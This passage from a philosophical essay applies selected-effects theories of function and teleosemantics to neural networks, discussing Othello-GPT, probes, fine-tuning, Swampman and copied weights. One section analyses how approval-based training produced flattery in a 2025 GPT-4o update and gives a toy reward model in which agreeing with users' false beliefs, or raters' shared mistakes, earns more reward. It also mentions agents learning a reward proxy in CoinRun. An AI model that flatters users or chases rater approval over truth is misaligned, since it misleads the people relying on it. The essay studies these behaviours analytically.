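The example is a problem for most of the theories discussed so far. It meets Neander's and Millikan's conditions, since the mutation is inherited, some people lacked it, and they were killed for lacking it. Garson's theory gives the same result, because Garson accepts every function that the traditional theory ascribes. Shea's theory does too, because natural selection is one of the processes that can produce his stabilised functions. On the propensity account, the eyes acquire the function even sooner, once life under the dictator counts as the group's natural habitat. Organizational accounts also have the problem, because the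 defect keeps the person alive and so preserves the defective eyes. Only Cummins's account avoids it, because it has no notion of functioning properly.

Graham first replies that people in such pain would hardly survive and raise children, so the mutation would die out. Plantinga had already answered a similar objection from the philosopher Michael Levin by imagining that kind outsiders shelter the victims. This answer seems sufficient, since a far-fetched example can still refute a definition.

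Graham's second reply is better. The dictator's scientists redesigned the eyes on purpose, so if functions come from designers, the eyes now have the function of causing pain. Plantinga himself says that a refrigerator can become a food warmer if someone reverses a crucial circuit, and that it then works properly by the new plan and badly by the old one. So his own theory also implies that the painful eyes work properly by the new plan. But this only shows that both sides have the problem. Graham then constructs a version without a designer, in which a burst of radiation causes the mutation and the dictator's men spare the children because they enjoy watching them suffer.

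Graham accepts part of the verdict on this version. In the first children with the mutation, the eyes still have the function of seeing, because selection favoured seeing in their ancestors, and so these eyes are malfunctioning. After many generations of killing, the eyes have acquired a new function, protecting their owners from the dictator's men, who might kill a patient whose sight a doctor restored. The eyes now work properly by this new standard, although they still work badly by the old one.

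Graham softens this verdict by comparing it with real cases. The eyes of fish that live in dark caves no longer have the function of seeing, and a gene that protects people from malaria can also cause sickle-cell anaemia. But the anaemia is a side effect of the gene. The pain in Graham's version makes the men spare the children, so it helps to protect them, just as the heart's pumping of blood helps to keep an animal alive. Someone who accepts the verdict should therefore accept that causing pain is one of the functions of these eyes.

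The old standard may not last, either. Graham adopts Godfrey-Smith's condition that selection for a function must be recent. After enough generations without selection for seeing, seeing is no longer a function of the eyes. Saying that they malfunction "by the old standard" would then be like saying that a cave fish's eyes malfunction because its ancestors could see. A selected effects theorist can still say that the blindness is terrible for the people who suffer from it, but gives up the idea that anything so bad for its bearer must be a malfunction.

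### Training that rewards a fault

A less serious problem with a similar structure can arise when people rate a model's answers. Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can produce *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model flatter users. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

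A small example shows how such a change could tip the balance. Suppose that a user states a false belief. Agreeing scores 0 for accuracy and 0.7 for approval, while correcting the user scores 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval. If approval makes up a proportion λ of the total reward and accuracy the rest, the rewards are

agreeing: 0.7λ

correcting: (1 − λ) + 0.4λ = 1 − 0.6λ

Agreeing earns more reward when 1.3λ is greater than 1, or when λ is above about 0.77. Training weakens the parts that make the model agree with false beliefs when λ is below this point and strengthens them when it is above. On a selected effects theory, the strengthened parts can acquire the function of producing agreement. If they do, they are functioning properly when the model tells someone that a foolish plan is brilliant.

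The same behaviour could come from other rewards, and the verdict would then be different. Suppose that users are right about some subject 80% of the time and the model, on its own, only 70% of the time. A part that pushes answers towards the user's opinion then makes the model more accurate, and training could strengthen it even if λ were zero. When the user is wrong, this part is sound but outside its Normal conditions, like the known-name features in the question about Karpathy. We can't tell from the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update which description fits, because OpenAI removed a whole version of the model rather than an identified part. To find out, one could repeat the training without the approval reward and see whether the part still grew stronger.

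Graham's distinction between earlier and later generations applies here too. A component that registers what a speaker believes is useful in pre-training because it helps predict what the speaker will write next. When training first rewards flattery, the component still has only its original function. It acquires the function of producing agreement only as further updates strengthen it because it produces agreement, and there may be no sharp point at which this happens.

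The raters could have selected for flattery without meaning to, even if they wanted good answers. A dog breeder who wants healthy puppies but always picks the ones with the glossiest coats is selecting for glossy coats. Garson holds that whether an effect is a function or a malfunction doesn't depend on anyone's goals or values. He allows that selection can work through people's choices, but then the function depends on the history of those choices, not on what anybody wants now.

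### What developers intend and what users need

OpenAI presumably called the flattery a fault because it had wanted a model that didn't flatter people. Intentions can give things functions. Graham argues that design and selection are separate sources of functions, and an important difference is that a designed function need never have been performed successfully. He quotes Plantinga's example of a badly designed refrigerator that is meant to keep food at 33°F but whose temperature varies between 70°F and 85°F. Its function is still to keep food cold. A selected function can't be like this, because an item has one only if earlier items performed it. So if the standard is what the designers intended, a model can fail from the day of its release and in every copy, which is what OpenAI's critics wanted to say about GPT-4o.

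It is less clear whether an intention for a whole model applies to parts that nobody knew about. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the strategies models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us". Nobody drew up a design for the circuits behind the refusals, which Lindsey and colleagues discovered in a finished model, though they describe these circuits as "designed to prevent the model from hallucinating".

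Perhaps an unknown part gets its function from what it contributes to the model's intended behavior. If developers intend a model to tell the truth, any part that helps it do so would have the function of helping. But then, as on Cummins's account, a damaged part that no longer helps would no longer have that function, so it could not malfunction.

Developers could also intend, without knowing the parts, that every part should serve the model's purpose. Graham allows that a designer can specify the circumstances in which a device should work by pointing at them instead of describing them, and perhaps developers can point at parts in the same way. But this intention would apply to all the parts alike, so every useless by-product would count as a failure. It also wouldn't give one attention head, but not its neighbour, the function of copying.

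The claim that intentions give a part its purpose is much more convincing once someone has found the part. If engineers learn about the known-name features and deliberately keep them in the next model because they prevent needless refusals, then preventing needless refusals is what the features are for. Similarly, a fallen stone would become a sundial in the full sense if the villagers set it upright to tell the time. But the features' purpose would date from the discovery and wouldn't explain how they arose.

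Millikan's derived functions offer a compromise between selection and intention. When a part is produced by training on human ratings, its derived function depends on why companies kept copying that practice. If they copied it because it made models more useful and accurate, a part that flatters people fails at its derived function. If they copied it because customers liked the resulting models, the same part may be working properly. Both reasons probably contributed, in which case the part could have conflicting derived functions.

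Users' needs provide another standard. Floridi and colleagues discuss a definition by the philosopher Maarten Franssen, on which a malfunctioning camera, for example, is one with some feature that gives people who want to take pictures a reason not to use it. By this standard, a flattering model malfunctions for someone who wants honest advice but may not for someone who only wants encouragement. The verdict could also change without any change to the network, if its users started to want something else. Floridi and colleagues object that the definition covers too much, since pollution is a reason not to use even a working car, and that requiring a decisive reason would cover too little, since people put up with malfunctioning cars that squeal.

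Users' needs are a good guide to what engineers should repair, and developers' intentions are a reasonable standard for a whole model. But for a part that nobody knew about, only the history of training seems to provide a function specific enough for the part to fail at. A flattering model therefore fails to do what its developers intended because some of its parts are doing what training selected them for. This is not a contradiction, because the model and its parts are judged by different standards. Engineers can fix a corrupted weight by restoring it from a saved copy, but restoring the saved weights of a part that training selected for flattery would bring the flattery back. To fix that, they would have to change the rewards or remove the part.

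### Whether a malfunction is bad for the network

A malfunction need not be bad for anyone. Graham cites an example from the philosopher Michael Tooley in which a virus destroys the mechanism in a man's cells that makes him age. The cells no longer work as they should, but he is healthier. Similarly, people who use a model to write staff lists might get better results if its induction head broke down.

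A further question is whether a malfunction can be bad for the network itself. Many philosophers think nothing can be good or bad for a thing without feelings, but others think drought is bad for an oak even though the oak feels nothing. John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued in 2013 that selection explains how this could be so. An oak's parts have functions because of what selection favoured, and what is good or bad for the oak depends on those functions. Artifacts have functions too, and Basl and Sandler accept that, on this view, artifacts also have a good of their own. If they are right, a network whose parts have selected functions presumably has one as well, and a corrupted induction head is bad for it.

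One could also run the argument in reverse. If it is absurd that a can opener has a good of its own, having functions isn't enough to give anything a good, and those who think an oak has one need another explanation. The flattering model makes Basl and Sandler's conclusion harder to accept. If training selected some of its parts for flattery, flattering people would be part of the model's good, and removing those parts would be bad for it, even if all its users were better off. Basl and Sandler could reply that having a good only makes something a candidate for moral concern. It would take a further argument to show that anyone ought to care about the good of a network that feels nothing.

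## Working out what a component represents

Researchers often say that part of a network represents something, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a text is in French. Anything that represents can also misrepresent, as a fuel gauge does when its needle points to "full" and the tank is empty. On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Roughly, a state represents whatever it has to correspond to for those systems to do their job. A gauge helps a driver refuel in time only if its needle corresponds to the fuel level, so the needle represents the fuel level even when it is stuck.

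Correlation alone can't give a state content of this kind. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although nobody thinks they represent it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a further difficulty that Fodor raised. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever she sees a dog, and occasionally when she sees a horse in bad light. If the state represented whatever it correlates with, its content would be "dog, or horse in bad light", so it would be accurate even when she sees the horse. If the state's function is to indicate dogs, however, it misrepresents the horse as a dog.

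In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) draw three requirements for representation from the main theories. A state must carry information about something, the system must use the state because it carries that information, and evolution or learning must have selected the state for carrying it. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet all three. In a well-known illusion, these cells respond to the edges of a triangle that isn't there. The cells are healthy but misrepresent the scene, so a misrepresentation doesn't show that a component is broken.

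### The frog and the pellet

A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at a small dark pellet flicked past it, because the pellet triggers the same cells in its visual system. Philosophers disagree about whether those cells misrepresent the pellet.

Millikan holds that what a state represents depends on what its user needs. Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is near. In the frog, the users are the mechanisms that aim the tongue and swallow what it catches. These mechanisms fed the frog's ancestors only when the tongue landed on food. On this account the cells represent food, so they misrepresent the pellet.

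On Neander's account, a state represents what its producer was selected for responding to. A frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement, but not to whether a thing is nutritious, so the cells represent something small, dark and moving. The pellet is all three, so the cells represent it correctly even though it doesn't feed the frog. They would misrepresent if they fired when nothing was there.

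Neander's and Millikan's versions of teleosemantics can appeal to the same history of selection, but they disagree about which part of it determines content, so knowing all of that history wouldn't decide between them. Biologists explain how a frog finds its prey by citing what its cells respond to, which favours Neander. But responding to small dark things fed frogs only because those things were usually edible, which favours Millikan.

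Shea bases content on what explains success at a task, which he defines as an outcome that a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this to frogs. Frogs are disposed to snap at little black flying things, but that disposition became stable because those things were usually flies, or usually nutritious. The task is therefore to catch flies, or food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet fails at it.

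Shea agrees with Millikan about the pellet, but his version also covers states that represent by forming a kind of map. Rats have *place cells*, each most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another. In some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, the match between the connections and the layout of the places explains the rat's success, and the cells represent places. Such a match is called a *structural correspondence*. Williams stresses that structural correspondences are easy to find, since the activity of a frog's neurons might happen to match the distances between asteroids. A match therefore gives a state content only if it helps to explain success.

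### A square on the Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer, only to predict the next move in lists of moves. The lists contain the names of squares, such as D3, but not the rules or the colours of the discs.

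Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two studies of the network. Li and colleagues (2023) found that its vectors encoded the state of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the vectors, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

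For example, Black opens with D3, which traps the white disc on D4 and turns it black. White can now play C3, E3 or C5. If the disc on D4 had stayed white, C3 would be illegal, and D2, F4 and D6 would be legal. So if researchers change the D4 feature from "yours" to "mine", the network should lower the probability of C3 and raise the probabilities of D2, F4 and D6.

On Millikan's version, we look at the later layers, which use the feature to predict moves. In training, these layers gave high probabilities to legal moves because the feature matched who owned the disc on D4. The feature therefore represents that the disc belongs to the opponent.

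Neander's version focuses on the earlier layers, which produce the feature in response to the list. The causes of the list include the moves that the players made in the game, but not the present colour of the disc. Black's move causes both that colour and the presence of D3 on the list. The feature therefore seems to represent something about the moves, namely that they are of a kind that leaves the disc on D4 the opponent's colour.

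On Shea's version, the network's task is to predict the next move, and it succeeds because its features match the board. All 64 squares have such features, so this may be a structural correspondence like the rat's. Before granting content to such a match, Williams asks whether later processing is sensitive to the internal structure and whether success depends on how closely that structure matches the board. Nanda's experiment is good evidence that later processing is sensitive to the structure. Success in Othello plausibly depends on the match, because the position of the discs determines which moves are legal.

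A misprint makes the three versions disagree. Suppose Black plays D3, but the person recording the game writes F5. According to the list, the disc on D4 is still white, so the network encodes it as "mine" for White and predicts F4, F6 or D6. But D4 is black on the actual board, and White plays C3, E3 or C5. On Millikan's and Shea's versions, the feature has misrepresented the disc, and the prediction has failed because of it. On Neander's version, the feature represents the list correctly. If its content extends to the players' moves, it misrepresents what Black did, but it still does not directly represent the disc.

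If no list in the training data contained a misprint, the colour of the disc and the colour implied by the list always agreed, so no update could have favoured tracking one over the other. Millikan and Shea could still say that the disc explains why players moved as they did. But if a program produced the lists by choosing legal moves at random, there were no discs or players, only a position stored in the program's memory. The "board" would then be an abstract position defined by the moves, and it would matter much less whether the feature represents the moves or the board.

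Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that training on lists of moves can produce a component that tracks something that doesn't appear in the lists, but weaker evidence that training on text can connect a component to physical things. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat games as a special case because games have fixed pieces and strict rules, unlike most of what people write about.

### Finding the user of a state

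A state can carry information that no other part of the system uses. Researchers often look for information with a *probe*, a small separate network trained to read some property from the vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the probe is not part of the network and gives the vectors no content. Landau and Keren argue that content depends partly on what the rest of the system does with a state. They also cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more chance correlations between their activity and whatever researchers are looking for. Nanda and colleagues changed a feature and saw the predictions change, which is better evidence than a probe because it shows that later layers use the feature.

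Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that teleosemantics takes a state's users for granted, because a state qualifies for content only if other parts of the system already use it to guide behaviour. The theory might correctly explain why a state represents flies rather than pellets, but Wu argues that it can't explain how a system first came to have any representations. Wu locates the problem in the organised use of the state, and agrees that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation.

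That organisation could arise through training. Before training, the later layers respond to the earlier ones in random and mostly useless ways. In the example of a path with two weights, the weight that produced a signal and the weight that passed it on grew together, because each weight's update was proportional to the other weight. Neither needed a function at the start. Likewise, a later layer only has to be affected by a vector, and doesn't have to treat it as a representation. If training then preserves the two layers because they work well together, the earlier layer becomes a producer and the later one a user.

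Wu could answer that this process yields only a "statistical encoding", which compresses regularities in the data and is used in a way that doesn't depend on what it is about. That worry is fair for many features, but we could test it in Othello-GPT because different lists of moves can lead to the same position. If the later layers use the D4 feature in the same way whichever list led to it, their use depends on the position, not on the details of the list. Wu also requires the system itself, not just an observer, to register a mismatch as a failure. Training does this through the loss, but a finished network may have no mechanism that does.

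### What predicting text selects for

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), two castaways on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place. It has never encountered a coconut or learned what the signals stand for, so the word "coconut" in its messages seems to refer to coconuts only for the castaway who reads it. Language models trained only on text appear to be in the same position.

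Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that such models have an indirect connection to the world. People write about fire because they have encountered it, so facts about fire affect the text, which affects the weights. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can think about it because of what others have said. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects that people supply all the text and ratings and can distort them freely, so nothing guarantees that a model's states correspond to the world. But a child who learns history at school has no such guarantee either, and if a dishonest teacher gives her false beliefs about Napoleon, those beliefs are still about him.

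Function is the harder requirement to meet. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports Butlin's 2021 argument that predicting missing words concerns only the relations between words, and so can't give a model's states functions that involve the world. Butlin has since changed his view, but Grindrod accepts the argument for models that have had only pre-training. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything. The model would presumably learn to predict that language well, even though its states would have nothing to represent except the language.

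This shows that a network can become good at prediction without representing the world, but not that a network trained on English does so. If someone raised frogs in a laboratory where pellets release food into the tank, their descendants' cells might come to represent pellets, but that would not change what the cells of wild frogs represent. What a component represents depends on what explained success in its actual history, and a network trained on the artificial language has a different history from one trained on English.

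Coelho Mollo and Millière's positive argument is about efficiency. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A network with limited room can often predict better by working out the situation and then the likely descriptions of it than by memorising the descriptions. Training would then favour states that track the situation, as it seems to have done in Othello-GPT. They offer this tentatively, and only for limited domains. (They also suggest that a few examples in a prompt can set up a temporary task involving the world, but no weights change in that case, so it is harder to see what has been selected.)

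To show what pre-training rewards, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that answers "Warsaw" is now wrong, but its answer still succeeds as a next-word prediction because most people still write "Warsaw". Pre-training would not have penalised a false continuation if it was the likely one.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that the features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together. This conclusion seems hasty, because a network whose task concerns only words may still use facts about the world to perform it. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first retrieve a country's real capital and then alter the answer to fit the writer.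 The altered answer would be the likely continuation, but an earlier component would have helped produce it by corresponding to the facts.

The meaning of "occur together" also matters. Williams expects that "Australia" appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". But suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the next word is "Canberra" nine times in ten. A component that relied on the most common pairing might give "Canberra" a probability of only 0.05, for a loss of about 3.0 whenever "Canberra" came next, while one that gave it 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.1. Training therefore selects against relying on the most common pairing here. If the claim is instead that features represent any regularity in which words follow others, it describes the whole network's task but doesn't identify what a particular component contributes to it.

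Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a certain vector. The researchers took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. It turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although in 37% of cases it had no effect. The vector could be for finding capitals or for finding the city that people most often mention with a country.

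Williams proposes testing such cases by adjusting the model's vectors in two separate ways, once to match the real capitals more closely and once to match the most common pairings more closely. Whichever adjustment improved the model's performance more would indicate which match the model had been using. For a model that has only been pre-trained, improvement has to mean better text prediction rather than truer answers.

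Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this with the locations of cities. When they pushed a model's vectors away from the values that corresponded to a city's true latitude and longitude, the model became much worse at naming the country. But Williams points out that they didn't compare this with any pattern in the text, and that they scored the answers for truth although their models had only learned to predict words. The result shows that the vectors affect the model's answers, but not that they do so because they correspond to the cities' real locations.

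### What fine-tuning adds

Developers often fine-tune a model by asking people to compare its answers. In one common method, training makes the answer that raters prefer more probable and the other less probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a case in which raters choose the more accurate answer. Training then preserves and strengthens internal states because they help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. On their view, those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. The states can be wrong, so a model that sometimes invents things may still have them.

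Grindrod thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between representing and not representing, since it is a relatively small addition to pre-training and models such as GPT-3 were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since quite simple animals have states with content. This seems right, because on a selected effects theory a short period of selection can matter more than a long one if it selects for the relevant effect. But fine-tuning can give the relevant function only to states that it strengthened or kept because they contributed to accuracy, so their argument wouldn't show that every state in a fine-tuned model represents the world.

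Grindrod proposes asking what the model's words mean instead of what its internal states represent. English words have meanings because of how people use them, and he argues that a model can use the words meaningfully by relying on that practice. If he is right, "Canberra" in a model's answer could refer to Canberra even if no component represented the city. Such a theory may be enough to interpret the answer, but it doesn't determine what a head or a feature represents.

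Cojocariu objects to the appeal to fine-tuning more fundamentally. A frog with faulty cells goes hungry, so the world its cells represent also selects them. A language model, by contrast, depends on its raters' contact with the world. Raters judge sentences against their own beliefs, and the model receives a number. Cojocariu concludes that training selects text that satisfies people in contact with the world, and that this doesn't put the model in contact with it.

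Part of this objection relies on a requirement that teleosemantics doesn't need. A dog that customs officers have trained to find drugs doesn't benefit from the drugs themselves. Its trained response can still represent drugs, because its handler gave it biscuits for finding them. A state's success conditions can therefore come from somebody else's purposes.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where it still recommends going outside for fresh air. The settlers' language soon adapts to their surroundings, but the model's doesn't. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, but such a map still represents Earth. The example shows only that the model's states, like the contents of most books, don't keep up with changes in the world. They could still have been about the world.

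The remaining part of the objection concerns the raters' beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. A handler who has hidden the drugs himself knows which suitcase contains them. If he only suspected certain passengers and rewarded the dog for sitting beside them, the dog might learn to detect his suspicions.

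### A question that the raters get wrong

Suppose fine-tuning includes the question "What is the capital of Australia?", and 70% of the raters believe the answer is Sydney while the rest believe it is Canberra. Each rater gives 1 to the answer they believe and 0 to any other, so "Sydney" scores 0.7 on average and "Canberra" scores 0.3. Training then strengthens whatever leads the model to say "Sydney", even though every rater tried to reward the truth.

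Suppose also that on every other question 80% of raters know the right answer, and let q be the proportion of questions on which most raters are wrong, as they are about Australia. The average rewards for two policies are

always giving the true answer: 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q

always giving the answer most raters believe: 0.8(1 − q) + 0.7q

The second policy earns 0.4q more. If 5% of the questions are of this kind, the advantage is 0.02. That is small, but the agents in CoinRun learned to pursue the coin when doing so increased their reward per level by only about a hundredth of the full reward.

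Only shared mistakes have this effect. On the other questions, a fifth of the raters are wrong, but the true answer still earns more than any false one, so training favours it. A model also can't exploit shared mistakes unless it can predict them from the questions. Internet text, which contains many popular misconceptions, would probably help it do this.

When raters' beliefs are false, rewarding what they believe selects for agreement with those beliefs rather than for truth. It is less clear what it selects for when their beliefs are true. When the model says that Paris is the capital of France, the raters reward the answer because they believe it, and they believe it because it is true. Truth therefore helps to cause the reward, unlike the colour of the balls in Sober's toy, which made no difference to where they ended up. But it does so only through the raters' beliefs, so if the French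 moved their capital and no rater heard of it, the rewards would stay the same.

The raters' beliefs are a nearer cause of the reward than the facts are, but this may not show that the model's states represent only beliefs. Similarly, when a rat learns where to find food, its brain may respond to the taste long before the food has nourished it, yet we don't usually conclude that the rat's states represent only tastes. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could add that the raters' beliefs agree because of the facts. Thousands of people who have never met agree that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and this explains the steady rewards better than a list of their separate beliefs does.

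Millikan's derived functions give a different reason to favour truth. If companies kept using human raters because raters' judgments are usually true, a component that leads to "Sydney" fails at its derived function even though the raters rewarded it.

What a component represents also depends on how the model arrives at "Sydney". The model might have one component that stores a capital for each country, with a false entry for Australia. Historically, that component helped mostly because its entries were true, so we could reasonably say that it represents capitals and is wrong about Australia's. Alternatively, one component might register Canberra as the capital, and a later component might replace it with the answer that raters expect, as in Williams's example of the writer who is bad at geography. The earlier component would then represent the capital, and the later one would represent what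 people believe the capital is. Researchers could look for this arrangement by ablating the later component and checking whether the model then answers "Canberra".

One could also repeat the fine-tuning with raters who have an atlas. If the same component formed but the model now answered "Canberra", the original component's function was probably not to track the first raters' mistake. If the component did not form, the mistake would have been part of what training selected the original component for. Neither result would show whether the model's other, correct answers count as successes because they are true or because raters believe them. That depends on whether we determine content by the nearest cause of the reward, the best explanation of the whole pattern of rewards, or the purpose of the training procedure.

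A component may represent a property other than "true" or "believed". In a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts, because the model's training differs so much from anything in human or animal life. For example, if raters spend two minutes on each answer, training may select a component for tracking whether an answer will pass two minutes of checking. People have no ordinary word for that property, but it could be what explains the component's success.

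Some training doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the answer. If a robot gets a reward when a sensor detects that a cup has left the table, the reward depends on what happens to the cup, or at least to the sensor. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that learn from images, language and records of movement together, and say that training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot to act successfully. A robot body isn't enough by itself to give a model's states new functions. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot then carries out, but SayCan's developers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so its states gained no new functions from what the robot did.

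## Functions after copying, further training and editing

On selected effects theories, a component's function depends on its history. But people copy, freeze, retrain and edit networks, so it isn't always obvious which history counts. Philosophers have mostly argued about the stranger case of something with no history.

### A duplicate with no past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy papers, and nobody can tell the difference. Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's did, but it isn't there because of anything earlier hearts did, so on a selected effects theory it has no function.

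Millikan accepts this result in *On Swampkinds* (1996). She says that none of Swampman's organs functions properly or improperly, except relative to somebody's interests. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. She argues that sciences such as psychology study groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so we can learn about most of them by examining a few. Students can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs copy their genes from a common stock and selection removes most variants. Swampman and Davidson also form such a group, since they have exactly the same physical structure. But nothing explains why Swampman should resemble the rest of us. We can infer that he salivates from the fact that Davidson does, but the fact that humans salivate doesn't explain why he does.

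This argument is weaker for networks. All copies of a released model have the same weights, and researchers safely generalise from one copy to the others. Grouping networks by their weights is therefore very useful to researchers, and a network that had the same weights by chance would belong to the group. Millikan could answer that many findings concern separately trained networks, which resemble each other because of how people trained them.

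Other selection theorists limit the theory to the actual world. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau says he used to think a good theory could override our intuition that Swampman has beliefs. Then a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau thinks it would clearly be wrong, although on his theory they would have no plans or projects. He now distinguishes the role a state plays from whatever fills that role. In our world, H₂O fills the role of the clear, tasteless liquid that we drink. If thirsty travellers in an imaginary desert found another liquid that did just as well, they should drink it, but this would not count against the chemical account of water. Similarly, states with selected functions fill the role of beliefs in our world, even if we ought to care about whatever filled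 it in another. Papineau admits that the theory would be false if there were many actual Swamppeople.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious doesn't save teleosemantics. Peter Schulte objects to the comparison between representation and water because being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, whereas a belief's present powers seem to come from the brain's present structure. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, replies that the nature of a kind need not be something inside its members, and that a shared history of selection makes representation a single natural kind.

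Whole networks that arise by chance will remain imaginary. Trott's smallest model has 14 million weights. If each takes 16 binary digits, the chance of getting them all right by tossing coins is about 1 in 10 to the power of 67 million. Single components, however, could arise by chance, because a head's random starting weights could make it copy a little before training. Papineau can't dismiss such heads as imaginary. But they are a minor threat, because their effect would usually be weak and training would soon begin to strengthen the useful ones.

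### Four origins for the same weights

Suppose four files contain exactly the same weights, including those of an induction head. Gradient descent produced the first, someone copied it to make the second, an engineer worked out the third by hand, and a faulty disk produced the fourth by filling up with random digits. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) distinguish an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure, which never began to exist, from its physical implementation. All four files implement the same structure, so if functions depend on history, they must belong to the implementations.

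The table shows whether the induction head has the function of copying tokens according to each theory, assuming that copying helps the network predict text.

| Theory | Trained | Duplicated | Written by hand | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | No, since networks have no genotypes | No | No | No |
| Millikan, direct functions | Only if growing stronger counts as spreading | As for the original | No, unless the engineer reproduced heads that had worked | No |
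| Millikan, derived functions | Yes, from what the training procedure is for | Yes, from what duplicating a model is for | Yes, from the engineer's purposes | No |
| Garson | If copying made the head outlast rivals for the remaining error | As for the original | No | No |
| Shea | Yes, through learning from feedback | As for the original | Only if the engineer kept the head because it did well in tests | No |
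| Bigelow and Pargetter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cummins | Yes, as a causal role | Yes, as a causal role | Yes, as a causal role | Yes, as a causal role |

The engineer's case resembles one that Papineau takes from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in which surgeons replace a damaged part of someone's brain with a silicon implant. The implant has an indirect history of selection, because it results from a technician's beliefs and desires, which have histories of selection themselves. A designed part can have a function it has never performed, so a hand-written head designed to copy fails at its function if it never copies anything, unlike a trained head that never learned to copy.

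Duplicating a file meets Millikan's definition of reproduction at least as well as heredity does, since any difference in the original's weights would have appeared in the duplicate's. A function based on persistence less clearly passes to the duplicate, which hasn't outlasted anything. But the duplicate has its weights because training strengthened the original head for copying tokens, so that effect explains the duplicate's weights as well as the original's. Denying that such functions pass to duplicates would also have the absurd consequence that no running network has functions based on its training, since a computer duplicates a model's weights whenever it loads them from a disk into memory.

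Duplication reproduces by-products as faithfully as functional features, just as a photocopier reproduces the smudges on a letter. It therefore gives no component a function that the original lacked, unless people choose what to duplicate. If somebody ran the fourth file, found that it worked and distributed it in preference to other models, later copies would exist because of what that file did. The network as a whole could then have a function, and its head could have one too if the head's copying helped to explain why people chose the network.

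A search can have the same effect. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* imagines that drifting gas briefly forms the symbols "1+1=2". The essay distinguishes things that some process has optimised from things that merely have the structure we would expect of optimised things, and it places the symbols in the second group. But it also tentatively suggests that searching all of space and time for such symbols is itself a kind of optimisation. This is more convincing when the search really happens. If an engineer generates tiny random networks until one works, and keeps that one, then unlike Swampman it is there because it works.

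After an edit, what training selected a component to do can differ from what engineers want it to do. Suppose an engineer sets an induction head's weights to zero because the head has been repeating private phone numbers, and a memory fault zeroes the same weights in another copy of the model. Both heads now fail to do what training selected them for. The engineer caused the failure deliberately, but a surgeon also acts deliberately in performing a vasectomy, and the severed ducts still have the function of carrying sperm.

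### Frozen models and recent selection

Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they release it, so nothing the model does afterwards affects them. Neander and Millikan don't restrict when selection must have taken place, so on their theories freezing would take away no functions that the parts already had. Godfrey-Smith's modern history view does restrict it. As Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, sets it out, an item has the function of doing F when

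1. it belongs to a family whose members copy some property C from one another;
2. members of the family are parts of biologically real systems;
3. members exist now partly because earlier ones contributed to the fitness of those systems under selection in the recent past;
4. selection favoured them because they did F through having C.

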